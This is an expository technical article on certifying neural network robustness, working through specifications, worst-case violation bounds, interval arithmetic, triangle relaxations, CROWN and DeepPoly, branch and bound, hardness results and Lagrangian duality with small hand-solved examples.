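# Sound certificates for neural network robustness: bounding the worst-case violation of a specification over an input ball

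## What a robustness specification says and what a certificate must prove

A robustness certificate is a proof that some property of a neural network's output, usually the class it assigns to an image, holds for every input within a stated distance of a given example. The need for such proofs arose with image classifiers, which can label nearly every test image correctly yet change a prediction when someone adjusts the pixels by small, carefully chosen amounts. Test accuracy does not expose this problem because a test set is finite, and infinitely many images lie close to each image in it. Researchers in neural network verification try to reason about all of these nearby images at once, much as researchers in program verification have long reasoned about every possible run of a program.

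Robustness has been studied more than any other property of neural networks. One reason, according to Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), is that it can be specified without mathematically defining what the network should recognize. Nobody can write down such a definition for cats, so nobody can prove that a network recognizes them. A robustness specification takes one image and its label as given and requires that small perturbations of the image not change the label. Albarghouthi's examples of failures that can matter include an autonomous car missing a slightly vandalized stop sign and malware that might evade a detector after a minor edit.

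A classifier with K classes computes a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, to K scores called logits. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities, but this preserves their order and so doesn't change the prediction. The network alternates affine maps, which multiply by a matrix of weights and add a vector of biases, with a simple nonlinear function applied to each number. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

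### From a statement about every input to a single number

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, write a specification as a statement about all inputs in a set S:

for all x in S, f(x) lies in the allowed set.

For robustness, S is normally an input ball, the set of all x whose distance from a nominal input x0 is at most ε. The usual distance is the maximum norm, ℓ∞, the largest change in any single coordinate, so every pixel may change by up to ε at the same time. Linear inequalities describe the set of allowed outputs, and a verifier can check them one at a time. Each has the form c·f(x) + d ≤ 0, where c is a vector with one entry per logit and d is a number.

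For one such inequality, let the property functional be

F(x) = c·f(x) + d,

which is positive exactly where the property fails, and let the violation value be

V = sup F(x) over all x in S.

The specification holds exactly when V ≤ 0. If F(x) ≤ 0 for every x in S, then 0 is an upper bound on F over S, so V, the least upper bound, is at most 0. Conversely, if V ≤ 0, then F(x) ≤ V ≤ 0 for every x in S.

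For these networks, the supremum V is a maximum. F is continuous because it is built from affine maps and ReLUs, and a continuous function reaches its supremum on a closed, bounded set such as a closed ball in finitely many dimensions. Some input x in the ball therefore has F(x) = V. If V is positive, this input violates the specification the most, and if V is 0, it lies on the borderline.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) uses the opposite sign convention. Its "satisfaction function" is non-negative where the property holds, so a network has the property if and only if the minimum of this function over S is non-negative. If the satisfaction function is −F, that minimum is −V.

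### The margin property, rivals and ties

Let i be the correct class and j a rival. The linear margin property requires that the rival's logit never exceed the correct one. To express it, put +1 at position j of the vector c, −1 at position i and 0 everywhere else, and set d = 0. This gives

F_j(x) = f_j(x) − f_i(x),

the rival's lead over the correct class. A classifier with K classes has K − 1 rivals, so robustness for one image of a handwritten digit is nine problems of this kind, each with its own violation value V_j.

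An input violates the specification if any rival class outscores the correct one, so the overall violation value is the supremum over x of the largest F_j(x). This equals the largest V_j, because the order of the supremum over inputs and the maximum over rivals doesn't matter. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combines the rivals into a single function h(x), the smallest of the differences f_i(x) − f_j(x), and requires h(x) > 0 throughout the ball. This h is the negative of the largest F_j.

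Papers also define i differently. Zhou and colleagues use the true label from the dataset, whereas *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the label that the network assigns to x0. The two labels are the same when the network classifies x0 correctly. When it does not, the first specification already fails at the centre of the ball, but the second may still hold. A proof of the second then shows that the network assigns the same wrong label throughout the ball.

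A tie is an input x at which a rival's logit equals the correct one, so F_j(x) = 0. The definition V ≤ 0 permits ties, but whether the prediction is still correct depends on how the program breaks them, which f does not determine. Albarghouthi assumes that ties do not occur. Zhou et al. and Ren et al. exclude them with a strict inequality, which in the present notation is V < 0. This is equivalent to F(x) < 0 everywhere in S because F reaches its supremum on S. Over an open ball, which excludes its boundary, F could be negative at every point and still have supremum 0. In practice, a bound strictly below zero satisfies both conventions, while rounding error could invalidate a bound of exactly zero.

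### A linear classifier, solved exactly

For a classifier with no hidden layer, V has a formula. Each logit is w_j·x + b_j, so F is also linear: F(x) = a·x + b, where a is the difference between the rival's weights and the correct class's weights, and b is the difference between their biases. Take two inputs, a = (1, −2), equal biases so that b = 0, and x0 = (0.5, 1). Then

F(x0) = 0.5 − 2 = −1.5,

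and the network classifies x0 correctly with a margin of 1.5.

Now let each coordinate move by up to ε. To raise F as far as possible, increase the first coordinate, whose weight is positive, and decrease the second, whose weight is negative. The first change adds ε and the second adds 2ε, so

V = −1.5 + 3ε.

At ε = 0.3 the worst input is (0.8, 0.7), where V = 0.8 − 1.4 = −0.6, so the specification holds with a margin of 0.6. At ε = 0.5 the worst input is (1, 0.5), where V is exactly 0, a tie. The closed ball contains this point. The correct class wins everywhere in the open ball of the same radius, though the supremum of V is still 0. For ε > 0.5 the specification fails.

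The 3 in this formula is |1| + |−2|, the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of a. A different norm on the input changes it. In general,

V = F(x0) + ε‖a‖*,

where ‖a‖* is the dual norm, defined as the largest value of a·δ over all changes δ of length at most 1 in the input's norm. It measures how much a linear function can gain per unit of permitted change. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and the Euclidean norm ℓ2 is its own dual. Dvijotham and colleagues state the Euclidean case for linear classifiers and note that earlier researchers built their methods on it. The example comes out as follows.

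| Norm on the input change | Dual norm of (1, −2) | V | Radius at which V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, largest single change | 3 | −1.5 + 3ε | 0.5 |
| ℓ2, Euclidean length | √5, about 2.24 | −1.5 + 2.24ε | about 0.67 |
| ℓ1, sum of all changes | 2 | −1.5 + 2ε | 0.75 |

For a given ε, the ℓ∞ ball contains the Euclidean ball, which contains the ℓ1 ball, so the worst-case violation V can only shrink or stay the same from each ball to the next. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

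The example also shows why a verifier has to check every rival. We can add a third class whose weight difference from the correct one is (0.5, −0.5) and whose bias difference is −0.75. At x0 this new rival is the runner-up, trailing by 1, while the old rival trails by 1.5. But the new rival's violation value grows more slowly, as −1 + ε, so above ε = 0.25 the old rival has the larger value. At ε = 0.6 the old rival has V = 0.3 and breaks the specification, while the runner-up is still at −0.4. A program that tested only the runner-up would wrongly declare the network robust.

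### What a bound can and cannot settle

This simple formula no longer applies to networks with hidden layers, and fast methods compute bounds on V instead. A certificate is an upper bound U together with the data or argument that proves V ≤ U. Such a bound is sound, meaning that it is never below V. Many certificates come from a relaxation, which is an easier maximization problem that allows every output the network can produce and some that it cannot.

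Suppose a verifier for the linear example uses only the fact that neither weight exceeds 2 in absolute value. Each coordinate then adds at most 2ε, so U = −1.5 + 4ε is a sound bound. At ε = 0.3, U is −0.3 and the true V is −0.6. The bound is loose, but it proves the specification because it is below zero. At ε = 0.4, U is 0.1 and V is −0.3, so the specification holds but this certificate does not prove it.

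So U ≤ 0 proves the specification. If U is positive, the specification may still hold, because the bound may be loose. Disproving it requires a counterexample, which is an input x in S with F(x) > 0. A verifier that finds neither a bound U ≤ 0 nor a counterexample must return "unknown".

People look for counterexamples with attacks. A common one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases F fastest and brings it back into the ball whenever it leaves. For every input x in the ball that an attack tries, F(x) is a lower bound on V. If any of these values is positive, the specification is false. If they are all negative, F may still be positive at an input the attack didn't try. In the linear example at ε = 0.6, an attack that changes only one coordinate finds no counterexample, since raising the first gives (1.1, 1) with F = −0.9 and lowering the second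 gives (0.5, 0.4) with F = −0.3. Changing both gives a counterexample, (1.1, 0.4) with F = 0.3.

No serious attack would miss a case this simple, but in a deep network F has many local peaks, and a search that climbs the nearest one can stop well below the highest. Dvijotham and colleagues cite earlier findings that weak attacks had led researchers to overrate the robustness of networks. Zhou and colleagues produced this kind of failure on purpose. For certain examples, they trained networks to misclassify a chosen point in the ball around the example but withstand attacks in the rest of the ball. They kept only the cases in which a stronger attack also found nothing, so the attack fails in every remaining case even though the misclassified point makes the specification false.

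The word "sound" applies to verifiers as well as bounds. A verifier is a program that returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and it is sound if it returns "holds" only when the specification holds. A bound's soundness is purely mathematical, but a verifier's also depends on its code, and Zhou and colleagues point out that an implementation may have bugs even when the method has a correct proof. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every specification that holds. Neither property is enough alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "holds" is complete. The crude bound above gives a verifier that is sound but incomplete, and Dvijotham and colleagues describe their own, far better method in the same terms.

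Branch and bound is the standard way to make a verifier complete. In the version that Ren and colleagues describe, the verifier first computes a bound from a relaxation. If that bound is inconclusive, the verifier picks one ReLU and considers two cases, one where the ReLU's input is negative and one where it is not. The ReLU is linear within each case, so the relaxation has less to approximate and the bound usually improves. Once the cases fix every ReLU, the network is an affine function on what remains of the ball, and maximizing an affine function under linear constraints is a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly. The procedure therefore always ends, but the number of cases can reach 2 to the power of the number of ReLUs.

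Boetius and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" differently, to describe programs that search for counterexamples. They call a searcher sound if it computes valid upper bounds on the minimum of the satisfaction function, which correspond to lower bounds on V, so an attack is sound by this definition. They call a searcher complete if it is certain to find a counterexample whenever one exists. A searcher with both properties is a "verifier", and one that is sound but incomplete is a "falsifier". Readers comparing papers therefore have to check whether "sound" refers to upper or lower bounds on V.

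### Why nobody expects a fast exact method

If every neuron in a network computes the identity function, verification reduces to a linear program (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, 2026). For ReLU networks, deciding whether some input in S has F(x) > 0 is NP-hard: a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of combinatorial problems for which nobody has ever found one. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof of this result and strengthened it. The problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output, and it stays NP-hard when the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. Some proofs mix ReLU neurons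 with identity neurons, but the problem is also NP-hard for networks with only ReLU neurons. The lecture notes show that two ReLUs can replace each identity neuron, because any number z equals max(0, z) − max(0, −z).

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows where the difficulty comes from, using a known NP-hard graph problem called multicoloured clique. Each node in the graph has one of k colours, and the question is whether one can choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. The paper constructs a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose maximum output determines the answer.

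1. Give every node its own positive whole number, chosen so that no two different pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property.
2. Give the network one input per colour. The value of that input stands for the node chosen in that colour.
3. For each colour, add a function with narrow spikes of height 1 at the numbers of that colour's nodes and the value 0 elsewhere. Three ReLUs make one spike.
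4. For each pair of colours, add a function of the sum of the two inputs, with a spike of height 1 at every sum that belongs to an edge.

Suppose the red nodes have numbers 1 and 2, the blue nodes have 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 2 to 4. The input (2, 4) scores 3, with 1 because 2 is a red node's number, 1 because 4 is a blue node's number, and 1 because their sum, 6, belongs to an edge. The input (1, 4) scores only 2, since 5 belongs to no edge. With k colours, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a multicoloured clique exists, and otherwise it is lower by at least 1. This holds even for inputs that fall between node numbers. A score above k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 requires every spike function to be positive, so each input must be within 1/8 of a node's number and each sum within 1/4 of an edge's number, and the nodes identified this way form a clique.

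If we subtract the lower value from the output, V is 1 when there is a clique and at most 0 when there is none. Any method that always decides whether V ≤ 0 therefore solves the clique problem. Froese and colleagues let the inputs range over the whole space. The argument also works for input balls, because all the node numbers fit inside a box with equal sides, which is an ℓ∞ ball. Rescaling the first layer's weights shrinks this ball to any radius.

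Froese and colleagues prove that approximating V within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. This follows from another of their results, that deciding whether the output is ever positive remains hard for networks with no biases. Such a network outputs 0 at the zero input, so its maximum over a ball around zero is either 0 or positive. An estimate within any fixed factor would have to be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so it would solve the hard problem. Approximating V within a fixed additive tolerance is hard too. In the clique network the two possible answers differ by at least 1, and scaling up the last layer's weights can make the gap large enough for such an estimate to tell them apart. So unless P = NP, every sound upper bound that a computer can find in polynomial time is loose by an arbitrarily large factor on some networks.

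A low input dimension makes verification easier only if it is very low. A ReLU network is affine on each of a finite number of regions, so a verifier can list them and solve a linear program in each. Froese and colleagues give the running time as roughly n to the power (ℓ − 1)d, for n neurons per layer, ℓ − 1 hidden layers and d inputs. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons can have up to 5,051 regions with two inputs and about 19 trillion with ten. They also show that this enumeration is essentially the best possible method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, which is a widely held conjecture about how long Boolean satisfiability problems take to solve.

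Verification remains hard even for narrow networks. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study deep networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and prove that verification is NP-complete when every layer has four neurons. They also prove that approximating the minimum output to within certain constant additive errors is hard at this width. They encode a list of true-or-false values as one number whose base-4 digits are all 1 or 3. The unused digits leave gaps between valid codes, which are needed because a ReLU network computes a continuous function and cannot jump from one digit to the next at a single point. An input need not be a valid code, so part of the network computes an error that is zero only near valid codes. At width 1 the problem is solvable in polynomial time, and widths 2 and 3 remain open for arbitrary inputs in the interval.

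Bournez and colleagues also consider the universal form of the question, whether every input satisfies the specification, and show that it is coNP-complete. A violated specification always has a short proof, namely a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. If every true specification also had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP and coNP would be equal, and most complexity theorists believe they are not. If they are right, some true robustness claims have only very long proofs, whatever method produces them.

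All of these theorems concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks designed to encode a puzzle. Training may produce networks that are much easier to verify, and some restricted problems are provably easy. Dvijotham and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, with inputs in a Euclidean ball. If the radius is below a threshold computable from the weights, a simple iteration converges to the exact worst input. For larger radii, they replace F by a quadratic approximation that a computer can maximize exactly, and the error in V is at most a constant times ε³. Neither result covers ReLU networks, because both proofs require the activation's slope to change gradually, and the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1.

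## A two-neuron network bounded by hand

A network with two ReLUs is small enough to solve exactly, which makes it easy to see how far each bounding method lands from the true violation value. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. This square is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around x0 = (0, 0). The network computes

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,

h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2).

The rival class's logit is h1 + h2 and the correct class's logit is the constant 2.5, so

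F = h1 + h2 − 2.5.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) uses the same hidden layer and sum in a deeper network.

Each ReLU is the larger of two affine functions, 0 and z, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions is convex, so F is convex too. Every point of the square is a weighted average of the corners, and a convex function's value there is at most the same weighted average of its corner values. F therefore reaches its maximum at a corner. At (1, 1) the hidden values are (2, 0), at (1, −1) they are (0, 2), and at the other two corners both are 0. The largest value of h1 + h2 is 2, so V = −0.5 and the specification holds.

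This shortcut rarely carries over to larger networks. F is convex here because both ReLUs have positive weights, but h1 − h2, for example, is not convex. Even when F is convex, the number of corners doubles with each additional input. Images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and Singh and colleagues point out that allowing just two values per pixel gives 2^784 images.

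### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest general method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. An affine layer with weight matrix W and biases b turns these into

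μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. This is the ℓ∞ formula for a linear classifier again, except that each coordinate now has its own radius. An increasing activation function such as the ReLU needs no formula at all, since applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new ends. If the intervals entering a layer contain every value that the neurons can take, so do the intervals leaving it, and the final bound is sound.

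In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. Every weight in the first layer is 1 or −1, so z1 and z2 have centre 0 and radius 2. Each lies in [−2, 2], and the ReLUs turn this into [0, 2]. Adding the two upper ends gives h1 + h2 ≤ 4 and

U = 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

The bound is sound, but it is 2 above the true V and proves nothing about the specification.

Each of these intervals is exact on its own, since z1 and z2 both reach −2 and 2 somewhere in the square. The bound becomes loose in the sum, because z1 and z2 share their inputs but the interval calculation treats them as varying independently. For h1 + h2 to equal 4, z1 and z2 would both have to be 2 at the same input, but z1 is 2 only at (1, 1) and z2 is 2 only at (1, −1). The pairs (z1, z2) that the network can produce fill the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which has area 8, whereas the intervals allow the whole box around it, which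 has area 16.

*Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) calls this kind of loss the excess width, which is the width of the computed output interval minus the width of the true range. Here the true range of h1 + h2 is [0, 2] and the computed interval is [0, 4], so the excess width is 2.

The same thing can happen at the output when two logits depend on the same neurons. Suppose the rival's logit is h1 and the correct one is h1 + 1. The rival trails by exactly 1 everywhere, but the separate intervals [0, 2] and [1, 3] only show that it leads by at most 1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last affine layer with the specification before they bound anything. Here h1 cancels and F is the constant −1.

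Interval arithmetic is fast, requiring about as much computation as running the network twice, according to Gowal and colleagues. They also say its bounds are often loose for arbitrary networks, though training can adapt a network to them.

### The triangle relaxation

A tighter bound has to keep some record of how h depends on z. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), three inequalities replace the equation h = max(0, z) when z lies in an interval [l, u] that contains both negative and positive numbers:

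h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality bounds h above by the line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Since the ReLU is convex, its graph stays on or below this line between them. In the plane of z and h, the three inequalities enclose a triangle. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear on the interval and no relaxation is needed.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is

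h ≤ 2(z + 2)/4 = z/2 + 1.

It is easy to check directly. For negative z, h is 0 and z/2 + 1 is at least 0 because z ≥ −2. For positive z, h equals z, and z ≤ z/2 + 1 because z ≤ 2. Adding the inequalities for the two neurons gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

So U = 0.5. The input x2 cancels, which cannot happen in interval arithmetic, and this removes half of the excess. But U is still positive, so the specification, though true, remains unproved.

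No upper bound below 3 follows from these two triangles, because at the input (1, 0), where z1 = z2 = 1, they allow h1 = h2 = 1.5. The real network computes h1 = h2 = 1 there. The maximum of a relaxed problem can therefore occur at an input that is not a counterexample, so a verifier has to run the network on that input before it answers "violated".

Ehlers gets more out of the triangles by assuming that a violation exists and looking for a contradiction. Suppose h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5 for some input. Then x1 + 2 ≥ 2.5, so x1 ≥ 0.5, and neither z1 nor z2 can be below 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. On the smaller interval [−0.5, 2] the upper line becomes h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and adding the two neurons gives

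h1 + h2 ≤ 1.6x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

which contradicts the assumption. The specification therefore holds. In a larger network, Ehlers's program finds the new ends of each neuron's interval by solving two linear programs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum, and it can repeat the whole round with the tighter triangles.

The triangle relaxation itself seriously limits what can be proved about trained image classifiers. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the exact optimum of the relaxed problem for various ReLU networks, to test whether faster verifiers were weak because they solved it only approximately. The exact optimum did not significantly narrow the gap between what the fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could break, so approximation was not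 the main reason. Dvijotham and colleagues show that their bounds from Lagrange multipliers have the same optimum for ReLU networks, so these bounds face the same limit.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this barrier with stronger inequalities that still concern one neuron at a time. The two-neuron network shows how. The triangle bounds h1 using only the sum z1, but the separate inputs give another bound, h1 ≤ 1 + x2. The difference h1 − (1 + x2) is convex, so it is enough to check the four corners, where it is 0 at three and −2 at the fourth. Similarly, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. The two right-hand sides sum to 2, which gives U = −0.5 and proves the specification without any loss.

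### Carrying linear bounds back through many layers

Solving linear programs is slow for large networks. CROWN and DeepPoly use the triangle's upper line without calling a solver. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and Singh and colleagues developed DeepPoly. DeepPoly comes from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used certifiers of that type.

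Both methods give each ReLU one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound. They then start from the output and work back to the input. *Certified but Private* (2026) breaks CROWN's backward pass into two alternating steps:

1. Replace every h in the current expression by one of its linear bounds in z. For an upper bound on the output, an h with a positive coefficient gets its upper line and an h with a negative coefficient gets its lower line.
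2. Replace every z by the affine function of the previous layer that computes it, and collect the terms.

Once the bound contains only input variables, the dual-norm formula for a linear classifier gives its maximum over the ball. In the example, the procedure ends with F ≤ x1 − 0.5. The weights (1, 0) have dual norm 1, so U = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which equals the triangle bound.

The lower line has to be chosen, because the triangle has two lower edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Keeping both for each neuron would give four lower bounds for h1 + h2 (0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2), and Singh and colleagues note that a sum of p such neurons would have 2^p. They keep one line, h ≥ λz. Any λ between 0 and 1 is sound, because λz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. CROWN and DeepPoly both pick 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines, so λ = 1 if u is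 larger than −l and λ = 0 if it is smaller.

On [−2, 2] the two areas are equal. DeepPoly's published rule then picks 0 and CROWN's picks 1, and the difference can matter. For h1 − h2, which is another neuron in Singh and colleagues' network, λ = 0 gives

h1 − h2 ≤ z1/2 + 1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2,

which is the true maximum. With λ = 1 the bound is z1/2 + 1 − z2, which equals −x1/2 + 3x2/2 + 1 and can be as large as 3. Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, work through the same network with λ = 1 and still arrive at 2. They evaluate the bound at every layer on the way back, as DeepPoly does, and keep the best value. At the hidden layer, h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≥ 0 already give 2.

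The rest of Singh and colleagues' network shows what happens with a second hidden layer. Write s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2, and let one of the outputs be

y = max(0, s) + max(0, d) + 1.

The second layer's ReLUs need intervals for s and d before anyone can relax them, and back-substitution supplies [0, 3] and [−2, 2]. Since s is never negative, its ReLU changes nothing. The other ReLU is at most d/2 + 1. This gives

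y ≤ s + d/2 + 2 = 1.5h1 + 0.5h2 + 2.

Replacing h1 and h2 by their upper lines, and then z1 and z2 by the inputs, gives

y ≤ 0.75z1 + 0.25z2 + 4 = x1 + 0.5x2 + 4 ≤ 5.5.

The true maximum is 5, at (1, 1), and plain interval arithmetic gives 7.

The upper bound on y is tighter if we collect terms before replacing h2 with a line. The coefficient of h2 is 1 in s and −1/2 in d/2, so collecting terms leaves 1/2. Zhong and colleagues save time by storing finished bounds for s and d in terms of the inputs and substituting those directly. The bound for s then uses the upper line of h2 and the bound for d uses its lower line, so the cancellation is lost and the bound on y rises to 6.

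They accept this loss because full back-substitution is slow in deep networks. Every layer needs its own pass back to the input, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of neurons per layer. On their machine, the CPU version of DeepPoly took around 40 hours to analyse one image on an 18-layer network. With stored bounds for blocks of layers, they could analyse networks of up to a million neurons in about an hour or less per image.

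The specification should also be back-substituted as a single expression. The other output in Singh and colleagues' network is max(0, d), and they want to prove that it is always smaller than y. Separate bounds put y between 1 and 5.5 and the other output between 0 and 2, so y minus the other output could be anywhere from −1 to 5.5. Back-substituting the difference itself cancels max(0, d) and leaves s + 1, which is at least 1.

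*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes back-substitution as a greedy, approximate way to solve the linear programs behind DeepPoly. Its bounds are sound but can therefore be looser than the best ones the triangles allow. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives the upper and lower lines the same slope. On large ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues used flexible lower lines to prove radii 19 to 26 percent larger on average than Fast-Lin's, in roughly twice the computing time. They find each radius by repeated trial, because changing ε changes the intervals and therefore the lines.

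The backward pass also works for other activation functions, as long as each can be bounded between two lines. For curved functions such as tanh, Zhang and colleagues use tangents and chords as the two lines. For less regular ones, *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) fits a piecewise linear function, shifts one copy up and another down until they enclose the activation, and derives the two lines from these copies.

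### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

Another way to prove the original specification is to consider the signs of z1 and z2 separately. Three cases cover the whole square.

1. If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0. Since z2 ≤ 2, h1 + h2 = h2 ≤ 2.
2. If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and h1 + h2 = z1 ≤ 2.
3. If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, then h1 + h2 = z1 + z2 = 2x1 ≤ 2.

Every input belongs to at least one case, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2 throughout the square. This gives U = −0.5, so the specification holds. The bound is exact, and the three calculations form the certificate.

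Branch and bound would find the same proof. It starts with the triangle bound of 3, which is inconclusive, and splits on z1. The case z1 ≤ 0 is proved without splitting on z2. For z1 ≥ 0, h1 equals z1 but h2 still uses its triangle relaxation, and the bound is 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, which is again 3 at the corner (1, 1), so this case needs a second split. Two ReLUs could require four cases, but this proof needs only three. On large networks, nearly all of the practical value of branch and bound depends on proving cases before every ReLU has been split.

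Ehlers uses a satisfiability solver to choose the cases. This is a program that searches for true-or-false assignments and records combinations that cannot work. A linear program checks each partial choice of signs, and when no violation is possible, a further calculation looks for the signs responsible. In the case z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, the condition z2 ≤ 0 is enough to exclude a violation, because h2 = 0 leaves only h1, which is at most 2. The solver can then rule out z2 ≤ 0 without also trying it with z1 ≤ 0.

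One can also split the input set and apply only interval arithmetic to each piece. If x2 is confined to a strip of width w, the upper bounds on z1 and z2 add up to 2 + w. Four strips of width 0.5 give h1 + h2 ≤ 2.5, so U = 0, which is enough only if the specification permits ties. Eight strips give U = −0.25. The direction of the cut matters, since halving the range of x1 leaves the half with x1 ≥ 0 at the original bound of 4. Xiang and colleagues' algorithm bisects a piece only if its output interval overlaps the forbidden region. They report that this took about 3 to 7 percent of the computation of an earlier simulation-based method. For a 784-pixel image, cutting every pixel's range once would produce 2^784 pieces.

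### Changing the correct logit

Raising the correct class's logit to 3.5 makes the true value V = −1.5. The triangle relaxation gives U = 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, which proves the specification, but the interval arithmetic bound, U = 0.5, is too loose to prove it.

With a correct logit of 1.5, V is 0.5 and the specification is false. The input (1, 0) is a counterexample, since both hidden values are 1 there and F = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. An upper bound on V cannot show that the specification is false.

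An attack will usually find such an input, but not from every starting point. In the quarter of the square where x1 ≤ −|x2|, neither ReLU is active and F is flat at −1.5. The gradient is zero inside this region, so a gradient-based attack that starts there does not move. From inside any of the other three regions, following the gradient raises x1 to 1 and reaches a counterexample. This is one reason researchers restart attacks from random points. Gowal and colleagues use ten restarts, and ten uniformly random starts would all land in the flat quarter about once in a million attempts.

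The table lists the bounds. In its last column, the correct logit is 2.5 and the input ball has radius ε instead of 1, so the bounds on h1 + h2 are 4ε, 3ε, 2.5ε and 2ε.

| Method | Upper bound on h1 + h2 | U, correct logit 2.5 | U, correct logit 3.5 | U, correct logit 1.5 | Largest ε proved, correct logit 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Triangle relaxation, CROWN, DeepPoly | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | about 0.83 |
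| Interval arithmetic on four strips | 2.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-neuron bounds in x1 and x2 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Three sign cases | 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Exact value V | 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

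## Certificates from Lagrange multipliers

In CROWN and DeepPoly, a fixed rule sets the slopes of the lines. Dvijotham and colleagues instead search for a good bound by attaching a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each equation in the network's computation and adjusting these numbers to lower the bound. Every choice of multipliers gives a sound bound, but a poor search can leave it loose.

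### Moving the layer equations into the objective

Write x^0 for the input, z^l for the numbers that affine layer l computes, and x^(l+1) for those numbers after the activation function σ. A network with L layers satisfies

z^l = W^l x^l + b^l and x^(l+1) = σ(z^l), for l = 0, …, L − 1.

Verification means maximizing c·x^L + d over all inputs x^0 in S and all values of z and x that satisfy these equations. The input determines every other value, so the maximum is V.

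The relaxation drops the equations and adds each one to the objective, multiplied by a number of its own. With multipliers p for the affine equations and q for the activations (μ and λ in the paper), the new objective is

c·σ(z^(L−1)) + d + Σ p^l·(z^l − W^l x^l − b^l) + Σ q^l·(x^(l+1) − σ(z^l)).

The second sum stops at l = L − 2 because the objective already contains σ(z^(L−1)) in place of x^L. Each z and x may now take any value in an interval that contains all its true values, whether or not the equations hold. Let U(p, q) be the maximum of this expression.

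Weak duality shows that U(p, q) is sound, however the multipliers were found. Running the network on any input x in S produces values that satisfy all the equations, so every bracket is zero and the new objective equals F(x). These values also lie in their intervals, so they are feasible for the relaxed problem, and its maximum is at least F(x). This holds for every x in S, so U(p, q) ≥ V.

The relaxed problem is also easy to solve. Only the equations tied the variables together, and without them each variable can be maximized separately.

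1. A hidden activation x appears only in a term of the form (coefficient) × x. Its best value is the upper end of its interval if the coefficient is positive and the lower end if it is negative.
2. A number z that enters an activation appears only in p·z − q·σ(z), which is a function of one variable on an interval.
3. The input appears in a linear function over S. For a ball, the dual-norm formula gives the maximum.

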